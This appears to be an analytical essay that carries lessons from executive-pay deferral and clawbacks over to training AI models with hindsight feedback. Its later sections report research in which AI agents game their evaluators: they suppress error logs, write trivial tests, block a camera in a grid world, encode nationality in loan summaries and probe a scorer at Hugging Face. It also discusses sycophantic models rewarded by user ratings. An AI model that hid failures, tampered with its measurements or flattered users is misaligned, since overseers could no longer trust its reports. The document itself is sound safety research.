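An example with invented figures shows the trade-off. Careful work takes effort that the worker counts as a loss of 10, and it never leads to a complaint. Careless work avoids this effort, but complaints about it surface at a steady rate. The firm pays a bonus after a set time if no one has complained. The worker values a payment about a tenth less for each year she waits, but the firm doesn't mind when it pays.

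| Years until payment | Chance that careless work has come to light | Smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 48 |
| 1 | 39% | 28 |
| 2 | 63% | 19 |
| 3.6 | 83% | 17 |
| 7 | 97% | 21 |
| 10 | 99% | 27 |

A bonus paid after six months has to be large because a careless worker would probably collect it too. Delaying the bonus lowers its cost until about three and a half years. After that, there is little left to learn about the worker's care, and the worker still wants compensation for each extra year of waiting.

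In an earlier draft, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2017) found that the wait should be shorter when the worker has better offers elsewhere. In the example, the cheapest bonus is worth 12 to her on the day she does the work. If a rival's offer means she won't accept less than 20, the firm has to pay that much anyway, and a bonus that large deters carelessness once the chance of catching it reaches 50%, after about 1.4 years. In a later draft (2019), they added that a worker who dislikes risk should be paid on more dates, with a performance hurdle that rises over time.

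### The rules in force in 2026

Regulators have written both deferral and clawbacks into law. Deferral withholds part of a person's pay until later facts are known. A clawback recovers pay already awarded when later facts show that the recipient hadn't earned it.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10D-1 in October 2022, and stock exchanges had to have matching standards in effect by November 2023. According to the SEC's staff guide for companies, *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a listed company that has to correct its accounts because of a material error must recover bonuses that executives received based on the wrong figures during the previous three completed financial years. The company must recover the difference, before tax, between what each executive received and what they would have received under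 the corrected figures. If an executive received $1 million and would have received $700,000 under the corrected profits, that amount is $300,000.

The rule covers both current and former executives, whether or not they caused the error. The company may not insure or reimburse them for the loss. It can skip recovery only in narrow cases, such as when collecting the money would cost more than the amount owed, and exchanges can delist companies that don't comply. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November 2026, would change what companies must publish about pay, including clawbacks. Rule 10D-1 isn't on its list of rules to amend. According to *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the existing disclosure requirements stay in effect in the meantime.

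The United Kingdom relies more on deferral. In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor, and the Financial Conduct Authority changed the rules for bankers who take material risks. The PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025) sets a minimum deferral of four years for all of them, whereas some senior managers previously waited seven. Banks must defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, so a banker with a £1 million bonus has £468,000 held back. People who have been in such a role for less than three months are among those exempt. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the rules became mandatory on 1 January 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year.

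The PRA's reasons for choosing four years closely match the theory. It studied how long bad outcomes of risk-taking took to come to light in recent years. Banks discovered 70% of them within four years but fewer than half within three, so the fourth year added a lot of information. One respondent to the consultation argued for three years, and another supplied data in which many problems had emerged by then, but the PRA kept to four. It also wanted British banks to compete for staff with banks abroad, whose job offers correspond to the worker's outside offer in the theory. Banks may pay interest or dividends on the deferred money, which makes waiting less costly for the banker.

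About three in ten bad outcomes would still surface after the minimum deferral period. The regulators rely on other measures for these, including clawback and a freeze on all of a person's unpaid awards during an investigation. A bank may also defer pay for longer.

### What managers did when clawbacks arrived

Many American companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the law required them, which let researchers study their effects. Among nonfinancial firms in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies, the number with clawbacks rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009. A 2012 study by Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai Yuan Chen and Yangxin Yu found that after adoption, financial misstatements fell, investors treated reported earnings as more informative, and audit fees went down.

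There are two other explanations for the fall in misstatements. Managers who would lose money by correcting an error have a reason not to correct it, and the corrections that triggered the clawback were also used to measure its success. Auditors who put in less effort also find fewer errors.

The same four researchers then looked for manipulation that wouldn't show up as a misstatement. Managers can raise this year's profit through accruals, the accounting entries that record income and costs before or after the cash changes hands. For example, they can underestimate how many customers will fail to pay their bills, which auditors look for. Managers can also raise profit by changing what the business does, such as cutting research or advertising, or offering discounts and easy credit to bring sales forward. No auditor will object to these changes, because the accounts are accurate. Researchers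 call them real earnings management.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, paired each firm that adopted a clawback with one that hadn't, matching on size, growth, debt, past corrections and other traits. This left 236 pairs and 3,556 yearly observations between 2000 and 2009. They then compared how each group changed over time, to remove lasting differences between firms and shocks common to all of them. The results below are in percentage points of a firm's assets.

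| Measure | Change at adopters, relative to matched firms | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accruals that inflate profit | −2.0 | 0.019 |
| Unexplained spending on research, advertising and administration | −2.4 | 0.023 |
| Unexplained cash flow from operations | −1.4 | 0.025 |
| Overall real earnings management | +3.8 | 0.001 |
| Accruals and real management combined | +2.6 | 0.064 |

Managers at firms that adopted clawbacks inflated their accounts less but distorted their business more. By another measure, 58% of adopters shifted from manipulating their accounts to distorting their business, compared with 30% of the matched firms. Profitability and share returns rose for a while at the adopters that distorted their business more, then fell back after three years.

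The evidence that total manipulation rose is weak, and weaker than the evidence for the shift. The p-value for the combined figure rises to 0.117 when the comparison accounts for how executives were paid, and to 0.194 when it covers only the years in which firms looked most likely to be managing their earnings. Chan and colleagues still have good grounds for saying that total manipulation didn't fall.

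The shift was concentrated where managers were under pressure to hit short-term targets. Among firms with high growth prospects, accruals that inflate profit fell by 2.7 points and real manipulation rose by 3.9 points. Among low-growth firms, the changes were 0.6 and 1.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The same contrast appeared between firms whose shareholders trade in and out quickly and firms whose shareholders don't.

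Firms chose to adopt these clawbacks, so something the researchers couldn't measure may have driven both the choice and the behaviour. Chan and colleagues estimate that such a factor would have to multiply a firm's odds of adopting by 4.64 to overturn the finding. About four in five of the 444 firms also adopted between 2007 and 2009, so much of the period after adoption falls in the financial crisis, when firms had other reasons to cut spending. The matched firms went through the same crisis, so comparing the two groups accounts for it unless it hit adopters harder. Later researchers have also suggested that better-governed firms cut research spending because they had been investing too much.

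Theory gives some reason to believe the shift is real. In a model by Ewert and Wagenhofer, which Chan and colleagues cite, tighter accounting rules make reported profits more trustworthy. Share prices then respond more to those profits, so managers gain more from raising them by methods the rules don't restrict. In the two-period model in *Clawbacks and Earnings Management*, a stronger clawback can cause managers to switch methods, and it can also make manipulation worthwhile where it wasn't under a weak one.

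Companies also seldom enforce clawbacks relative to the number of accounts they correct, partly because powerful managers can resist a correction or go to court (*Clawback enforcement heterogeneity and the horizon of executive pay*). The evidence from voluntary clawbacks may not predict the effects of Rule 10D-1, which removes most of the board's discretion over whether to collect.

### What carries over to training an AI

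Under deferred pay or a clawback, a manager can lose money she expects or already has. A model in training receives only adjustments to its behaviour. The equivalent of deferred pay is to delay the adjustment until the outcome is known. The equivalent of a clawback is to adjust the model immediately on a provisional score, then adjust it in the opposite direction later. Until then, users deal with a model trained on the provisional score, and the later correction may not exactly restore its earlier behaviour.

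The threat of a clawback can change a manager's conduct before anyone enforces it, so even a rarely applied penalty might restrain an executive who fears being the exception. Ordinary training changes a model's behaviour only through the scores the model actually receives. A rarely applied penalty would therefore do almost nothing to an AI adviser in training, unless the model could reason about how its developers would score it. Developers who borrow the idea would have to enforce it far more consistently than company boards do.

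Delaying a model's reward has different drawbacks from deferring an employee's pay. A model has no living expenses and can't leave for a rival employer, so neither concern limits the delay to four years. The delay is limited because the developer wants to improve the product sooner and because it is difficult to learn from late outcomes.

It is harder to ensure that the score reaches the same model that gave the advice. Rule 10D-1 still applies to executives after they leave, but a developer may have replaced the model by the time the results of its advice are known. The developer then uses the score to adjust a successor that might have advised the buyer differently.

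To reward honesty, a scoring rule also needs an outcome that becomes known whatever the forecaster says. An election takes place regardless of the forecast, but a buyer finds out whether an item suits her only if she buys it. Suppose an adviser believes the probability that it suits her is 0.3, and receives 1 − (o − p)² if she buys and nothing otherwise, where p is the reported probability and o is 1 if the item suits her and 0 if not. An adviser who reports 0.3 earns nothing because she doesn't buy. Reporting 0.51 makes the sale and earns about 0.75 on average, so a strictly proper rule rewards overselling when it is applied only after purchases.

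Removing the constant 1 reverses the problem. Every purchase then lowers the adviser's reward, while talking the buyer out of even a good item does not. Avoiding both distortions would require finding out how the item would have suited buyers who declined it, for instance by giving it to a random few of them. A separate difficulty arises when forecasters can influence the event they are forecasting.

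The managers' shift from manipulating accounts to manipulating real business activity is the finding most likely to carry over to AI agents, since it doesn't depend on money. It requires that training or pay still push an agent towards a short-term target, and that a late penalty cover only some of the available ways to reach it. An assistant rewarded for ratings and penalized when a claim proves false meets these conditions, and it could turn to true but misleading statements. In the American data, the shift was strong at firms under heavy short-term pressure and undetectable at the rest. This suggests that developers should reduce the weight on immediate ratings rather than rely on a late penalty to offset them.

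## Whether later judgments differ from immediate ones and whether they are better

If developers give immediate ratings less weight, they need another signal. They could use ratings that users give after seeing the consequences of the advice, provided that these later judgments differ from the immediate ones and are closer to the truth.

The clearest evidence of a difference comes from the shopping study with 200 people, in which ratings of the misleading assistant fell by more than a point out of five after the researchers told buyers whether the product met their requirement. But users of a real assistant usually have to find this out for themselves, and some never do.

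### Which harmful conversations users upvote

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They use the term disempowerment potential for the risk that a conversation will lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's suspicion that her family is spying on her, declare that her partner is toxic, or write a breakup message that she sends word for word.

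Another Claude model graded each conversation as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Its grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe form, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle.

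To learn what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up among such conversations with the share across the whole set.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Higher |
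| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made value judgments that weren't her own | Substantially lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Substantially lower |

The two low rows are low partly because the classifier often identified those conversations by the user's own regret, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs up afterwards. The row about false beliefs is more informative. In about 50 conversations from the December sample, users had adopted conspiracy theories and similar beliefs, and many had acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or faced legal trouble, but most still held the belief.

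These figures compare different conversations, so they don't show anyone changing their mind. People who come to an assistant for validation may also give high ratings whatever it tells them, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Still, across a large pool of real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, conversations with these harms were not generally rated lower, as they should have been if users had found the harms obvious and unpleasant.

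Developers can filter such ratings before training on them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring one. Giving it more answers to choose from made little difference to how often it picked a disempowering one. The preference model was therefore more neutral than the users, but it didn't steer away from disempowering answers either.

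### Harms that hindsight misses

Hindsight feedback can correct only the harms that reach the evaluator, and when the evaluator is the user, that means the harms she notices. The buyer's case shows how much this matters. Suppose that when an item doesn't suit her, she notices with probability n and otherwise rates the sale as a success. For an item with a 0.3 chance of suiting her, overclaiming then earns an average hindsight score of

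0.3 + 0.7(1 − 2n) = 1 − 1.4n

Honest advice still scores 0, so it outscores overclaiming in hindsight only if n, the share of disappointed buyers who notice, is above 0.71. If only half notice, overclaiming scores 0.3 and training will encourage it.

A missing feature on a television is fairly easy to notice. For someone who now believes that her relatives are watching her, n may be close to zero, because she reads each new event as further proof. Waiting longer won't help unless something happens that she can't explain away. A simulated consequence could help if the world model supplied information she would never have discovered, as it did in the shop, but the model has to have that information.

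Other failures produce no event for the user to regret later. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau et al. in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants without any gain in well-being. A user whose life stays the same may give a later rating much like the first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which thumbs-up data probably helped make a model worse. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

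OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so its account supports the argument against immediate ratings without measuring their effect.

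Before releasing the update, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model and compared their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The results favoured the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Thumbs ratings are a poor test of whether training on thumbs ratings has gone wrong, because any answer that wins undeserved approval in training will win it again in the test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time.

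A few days earlier, in a shorter account titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret. It would do less for users like those in the Claude data who adopted false beliefs and remained satisfied.

### Eight people who rated the same answers twice

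To see whether people revise their judgments of everyday advice, researchers have to ask the same person about the same answer more than once. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher and colleagues did this with BITE, an extension for the Chrome browser. It works as follows:

1. A language model sorts each conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini into one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, or sets it aside.
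2. If the conversation fits a topic, a small window asks the user to rate it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and trust.
3. When the user later reads an email in Gmail, the same model sorts the email by topic.
4. If the topics match, the extension compares the words in the email with those in the conversation. It divides the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either.
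5. If the result is above 0.5, a window shows the user her original question and the answer, and asks for a second rating.

If someone asks a chatbot where to go on holiday, a booking confirmation might prompt them to rate its suggestions again. But the word test makes such a match hard. Two texts with 100 distinct words each need 67 in common to pass. A conversation with 300 distinct words can never match an email with 100, because their overlap score can't exceed a third. Emails that repeat much of the conversation are therefore more likely to trigger a new rating, and a short confirmation of a real purchase may not. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say that a matching email doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice.

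Eight people used the BITE extension for two weeks. All were under 35, and most were students. The extension recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Of the 182, 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Half of the second ratings came within 47.9 hours, and the delays varied less than one would expect given that the trigger depends on when emails arrive.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
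|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Every quality moved in the unfavourable direction, but only the change in trust is significant at the usual 5% level, and only narrowly. The paper mentions no correction for running five tests. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one of the five would fall below 5% about 23% of the time. The simplest correction, multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, raises the p-value for trust to 0.225.

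Probably only three or four participants changed their ratings of clarity and harmfulness. All 29 changed clarity ratings fell. If those ratings had been independent and equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen by chance far less than once in a million times, yet the reported p-value is 0.068. The test gives exactly that value when it compares averages for four people that all moved in the same direction. The p-value for harmfulness, 0.083, fits three people. The tests therefore probably compared participants rather than individual ratings, which is the right choice because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

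The study also had no comparison group that gave second ratings without a triggering event. Some of the drop could come from asking people to look again, since ratings that start near the top of the scale have little room to rise. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily chatbots agree with their users.

The interviews are more useful than the averages because they show how people changed their minds. In three cases, the person learned something from outside the conversation. One participant had relied on ChatGPT to tell colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence. A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed, and the participant confirmed this elsewhere and lowered the rating. Another followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it and found the meal disappointing, though that conversation wasn't among those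 rated. A third raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the topic.

But the lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. The study didn't measure objective results, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the revisions could reflect better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight bias.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in a 1988 experiment in which 20 students read 15 medical cases that differed only in who made the decision and whether it succeeded. The students rated the successful decisions higher.

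Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered online study of 692 people. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and extend his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He or his physician chose the operation. Some participants then read that it had succeeded and others that it had failed, and all rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

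The chance of dying was 8% in every version, so the result gave no further information about whether choosing the operation was wise. By a rough count it was, because the man could expect about 10 more years without the operation and an average of 13.8 with it (a 92% chance of about 15). Yet average ratings were higher after a success than after a failure, by 0.77 standard deviations in one pair of groups and 1.1 in the other. With gaps of that size, someone who read about a success would rate the decision higher than someone who read about a failure roughly 71% to 78% of the time. Even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.08.

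The original experiment found smaller gaps, from 0.21 to 0.53. Its students saw both results and could remember their earlier ratings, and some deliberately kept the two ratings the same. Each participant in the replication saw only one result, as does a user who rates an assistant after following its advice, so the replication's larger gaps are probably the better guide to hindsight feedback.

The result of a decision is sometimes relevant, though. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth illustrated this in 1975 with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, then draws a fifth that is blue. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that it is now right to put the probability of blue above 50%. If every mixture was equally likely at first, that probability is 4/7, or about 57%.

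The buyer is closer to the person with the urn than to the man's physician, because she doesn't know how reliable her adviser is. Suppose an adviser tells her that an item has a 90% chance of suiting her, and that half of the advisers who say this are honest while the other half sell items whose true chance is 30%. The probability that her adviser overclaimed rises from 50% to 88% if the item doesn't suit her, and falls to 25% if it does. She would therefore be right to give a lower rating after a bad result, unless she had known the true odds all along, as the participants in the operation experiment did.

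### Remembering the past as more predictable than it was

Hindsight bias is a separate error, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. It matters when an evaluator tries to be fair by asking what the agent could have known. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes the standard test, which Fischhoff introduced in 1975. Students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Four of the five groups first heard that one of the endings had occurred, a different one for each group. The fifth group was not told the ending, so its estimates show how likely each ending looks without hindsight.

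Replications of this experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three. One with 890 people, published in 2021, found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. The entry classes the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Outcome bias has a better record, but only one replication is listed.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can set aside their knowledge of an outcome. According to *I knew it all along*, a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff found that they couldn't, even after being warned about hindsight bias and told to avoid it. However, in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew what had happened put its probability at 59% on average. When the researchers then asked them to judge as someone who didn't know, their average fell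 to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias.

The bias also has several parts, which can shift in different directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated an outcome as 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable after it happened than before. Yet they remembered their own expectations as 7.2 points closer to the outcome than they had been. An evaluator with both tendencies could excuse the adviser because she thinks nobody could have foreseen a bad outcome, while believing that she had expected it.

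An error of 10 percentage points would matter less to the buyer than the adviser's pitch, which moved her belief that the item would suit her from 0.3 to 0.9. If the item happened to suit her and she misjudged the earlier odds as 0.4 instead of 0.3, she should still conclude that the adviser was wrong to recommend it. If the true odds were 0.45, the same error would push her estimate above one half, and she would approve of a bad recommendation. So hindsight bias is most likely to change her verdict in close cases, where a wrong verdict does the least harm on average.

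Developers can record the evaluator's estimate before the outcome is known instead of relying on her memory. The quality of that estimate depends on the information she had, so it should come from before the adviser's pitch or from someone who never heard it. Written estimates also guard against a problem described in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), where people who don't notice how much an event has changed their view underestimate how much they still have to learn.

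### Answering for results or for methods

In the forecasting tournament by Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, accountability for results improved accuracy, which is evidence against responding to these biases by judging people only on how they decide. Forecasters who answered for their results pulled further ahead of those who answered for their methods as the tournament went on, although behavioural researchers had warned that people who must answer for outcomes tend to judge worse. The forecasters who answered for their methods shared knowledge that helped other people more. Combining both kinds of accountability gave better accuracy than methods alone and better sharing than results alone.

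Forecasting suits accountability for results unusually well. Each forecaster answered many questions, the answers were clear, and a formula computed the scores, so outcome bias could not affect them. A user who rates one piece of career advice two years later has none of these advantages. Moreover, the tournament tested how accountability changes the people being judged, not whether a person judging them in hindsight would be fair.

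### When a bad decision gets lucky

Judgments made in hindsight can be wrong in most individual cases and still be right on average. Suppose an assistant advises homeowners to skip a $600 annual insurance policy against a $50,000 loss that strikes 1 home in 50 each year. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, so skipping the policy costs homeowners $400 on average. Yet in any one year, 98% of those who follow the advice end up $600 better off and have good reason to thank the assistant.

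If the losses are independent, the misleading impression fades slowly as the evaluator looks at more homes.

| Homes followed for a year | Chance that skipping insurance looks like the better choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 30 | 55% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

The average is right only because it counts the loss in dollars. If each homeowner gave +1 for a good year and −1 for a bad one, the advice would average 0.96, and following more homes would only increase confidence in the wrong verdict. A five-star rating has a similar defect, since its lowest score is one star whether the homeowner lost $700 or $50,000. Outcome bias does little harm over many cases when scores are proportional to the size of the results.

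## When the agent can change the outcome or its measurement

Hindsight feedback depends on the outcome signal, the measurement or report that tells the evaluator what happened. An agent that can influence this signal has a new way to earn approval it doesn't deserve. An assistant that tells homeowners to skip insurance can't influence fires and storms, so following 1,000 homes for a year would show that its advice is bad. If the assistant also filed misleading damage reports, following more homes would only make the average of those reports more precise.

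### Two simulated futures with opposite results

Liang and colleagues trained shop assistants using simulated consequences, and the assistants learned to stop inventing features. Farquhar and colleagues followed nearly the same steps in a loan experiment, but there simulated consequences taught the agent to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of a summary.

| | Shop | Loan office |
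|---|---|---|
| What the agent writes | Advice to a customer | A summary of an application |
| Who acts on it | A simulated customer, who buys or doesn't | A frozen model, which accepts or rejects |
| What the score depends on | Whether the product has the feature she needs | Whether the decision matches the records |
| Can the agent change those facts? | No | No |
| What earns a high score | A purchase that suits her | A decision that follows nationality |

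In both cases, the agent could influence a decision but not the facts behind the score. The last row explains the opposite results. In the shop, the weak point was the customer's forecast, and hindsight replaced it with a fact she cared about. In the loan office, the weak point was the records, because the agent could raise its score in a way the researchers wanted to prevent. Foresight approval avoided this problem because the model that rated the summaries did not use the records.

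Farquhar and colleagues respond directly to the shop experiments, presenting the loan result as a concrete way for hindsight feedback to fail. They expect foresight approval to be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities, even though it would leave sycophancy for other methods to address. The loan result supports their warning about flawed outcome measures, but it doesn't show that hindsight feedback would fail in a shop with an accurate feature table. Hindsight feedback could still be unsafe when the records are wrong, despite the shop results.

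### Which method suits which task

The comparison suggests two questions about any task. Can the agent make a plan look better to the evaluator without improving it? Can it raise the outcome signal without producing a better result? The table sets out the four combinations of answers. It is inferred from the two designs, and neither team tested it as a whole.

| | Outcome signal hard to exploit | Outcome signal easy to exploit |
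|---|---|---|
| **Forecast hard to influence** | Either method works. Example: a move in Go | Foresight approval. Example: an agent that writes its own tests |
| **Forecast easy to influence** | Hindsight feedback. Example: the shop assistant | Neither method is enough alone. Example: a fund manager who pitches an investment and also writes the statements |

When the outcome and its measurement are both hard for the agent to influence, feedback based on real outcomes has an advantage because it also rewards good actions that no overseer foresaw, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Foresight approval has the advantage of an immediate score.

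The shop fits its place in the table only if the evaluator learns enough, which the dishwasher customer didn't.

A task's position in the table can also change as the agent gains abilities. A chatbot that only answers questions can't edit the shop's product list, but an agent that manages the website might. A more persuasive agent also has more influence over forecasts. Both changes move a task toward the bottom right of the table, where developers would have to restore one trustworthy signal before either method could help. For instance, they could have a separate bank report the fund's balance, or take the forecast from someone who never heard the pitch.

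Developers who don't know which score the agent can influence could collect both and count only the lower one, so that the agent would have to corrupt both. They should compare averages over many similar sales, because even a good recommendation often fails in a single sale. Recommending an item with a 0.6 chance of suiting the buyer is worth 0.2 on average. Taking the lower score for each sale would reduce that average to −0.28, and the agent would learn not to make such recommendations even when they are honest. Neither team tried this combination.

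### Hiding a failure

An agent can influence the outcome signal by hiding bad results from the evaluator. A buyer who doesn't notice a bad purchase rates it as a success, so overclaiming can score higher than honest advice even in hindsight. If an item has a 0.3 chance of suiting the buyer and she fails to notice a share h of bad purchases, overclaiming scores −0.4 + 1.4h on average. This beats honest advice once h exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

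| Share of bad purchases she doesn't notice (h) | Average score for overclaiming | Chance that a purchase without a complaint suits her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 | 100% |
| 20% | −0.12 | 68% |
| 40% | 0.16 | 52% |
| 60% | 0.44 | 42% |

The real value to her is −0.4 in every row. If h depended only on the product, developers could estimate it and restrict hindsight feedback to products with obvious faults. But an assistant that also sets up the television, answers questions about it and handles returns has many ways to raise h. Each ten-point increase in h adds 0.14 to the score of an overclaimed sale, so training could teach an agent to hide failures even while overclaiming still scores below honesty.

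Honest advisers face the same incentive. If the item has a 0.6 chance of suiting the buyer, an honest sale earns an average of 0.2 + 0.8h, so the adviser gains by concealing the bad outcomes, which follow four sales in ten.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave the first full mathematical treatment of this problem in RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assumed that the evaluator sees only part of what happened, fills in the rest from her beliefs, and prefers whichever result looks better on average. Training then favours the agent whose results look best to her, even if another agent's results are better.

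Their main example is a software assistant that is supposed to install two packages while an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the second package, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors. If she underestimates the probability of hidden errors, suppressing them becomes the assistant's best strategy. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which an agent earns a higher score by making the evaluator overestimate its results.

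Suspicion causes a different failure. In a second example, the software logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves no trace. An evaluator who assumes that an empty log means the assistant skipped the job will teach it to print long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent gives up some real value so that she doesn't underrate it. They compare it to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

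They prove that, under some conditions, an agent that is best in the evaluator's judgment but not in fact must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an agent that is best in fact but not in her judgment. One condition is that what she sees depends in a fixed way on what happened. The result also covers DPO.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves wouldn't be fooled on average. A buyer who knew that h was 60% would know that only 42% of the purchases without complaints were good, and would score each of them at −0.17 instead of +1. Overclaiming would then average −0.4 again, as it would for every value of h. Lang and colleagues prove this in general but call it unrealistic, because the evaluator would have to know the agent's behaviour precisely. Training also keeps changing that behaviour, so an estimate of h from last month may be wrong today.

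Lang and colleagues also tested a more practical correction, in which the training method accounts for the evaluator's beliefs when it interprets her choices. In four small cases with a simulated evaluator, standard training never found the best behaviour, and the corrected method found it in three, one of which they attribute to luck. In the remaining case, the corrected agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback on logs cannot reveal how she values the difference. The method also needs to know her beliefs, which the researchers could specify because the evaluator was simulated.

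They also suggest combining partial observations, which are easy to collect, with a few full ones that take more work, and this is easier to apply. Suppose the assistant hides every bad purchase from the buyer, and auditors check a random share of sales. If each failure they find scores −1, they must check more than 71% of sales for overclaiming to score lower than honesty, but if it scores −20, checking 7% is enough. This works only if the assistant can't predict which sales the auditors will check and training includes enough audited sales for the large penalty to affect what the assistant learns.

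Later work on hindsight feedback has moved the problem from the conversation to the outcome. A user who rates what she notices sees only part of the outcome too, so the agent has the same incentives as when she rates the conversation. Simulated outcomes avoid this only where the world model's output includes the relevant fact.

Foresight approval helps if the overseer can see the step that hides errors, because she can read the command and refuse to approve it. The protection weakens if developers show her each action's immediate result before she scores it, as a commenter on the MONA blog post recommended. If she relies on the log and doesn't read the command, the agent could win her approval within a single step by suppressing errors.

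### Tampering with the measurement

Tampering changes the measurement of an outcome, whereas hiding a failure leaves the measurement intact. In the MONA programming experiment, the agent wrote ten trivial tests for judging its own program, so the share of tests passed no longer measured whether the program worked.

Camera Dropbox, a grid world in which an agent blocks a camera so that it can push a second box into a hole, shows why small penalties rarely deter an agent from tampering with measurement. Each box in the hole earned a reward of 1, and each step reduced the reward by 0.01. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so the total step penalty could not exceed 0.5, and the extra moves needed to block the camera were always worth making for the second box.

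Making tampering harder helped when agents had a limited optimization horizon. Farquhar and colleagues used partly transparent boxes, so that the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could optimize before it learned to cheat. When they removed the overseer's approval altogether, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it cheated less than an agent guided by very inaccurate approval. A poor forecast from the overseer can therefore be worse than none, because it may happen to reward the first step toward cheating.

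A MONA agent can still tamper within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the programming task, an agent could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. This would need no preparation in an earlier step, so ignoring later rewards wouldn't prevent it. The overseer would have to read the code or use tests that the agent had never seen.

Agents also target scorers outside toy problems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face. Staff of the research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated, and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

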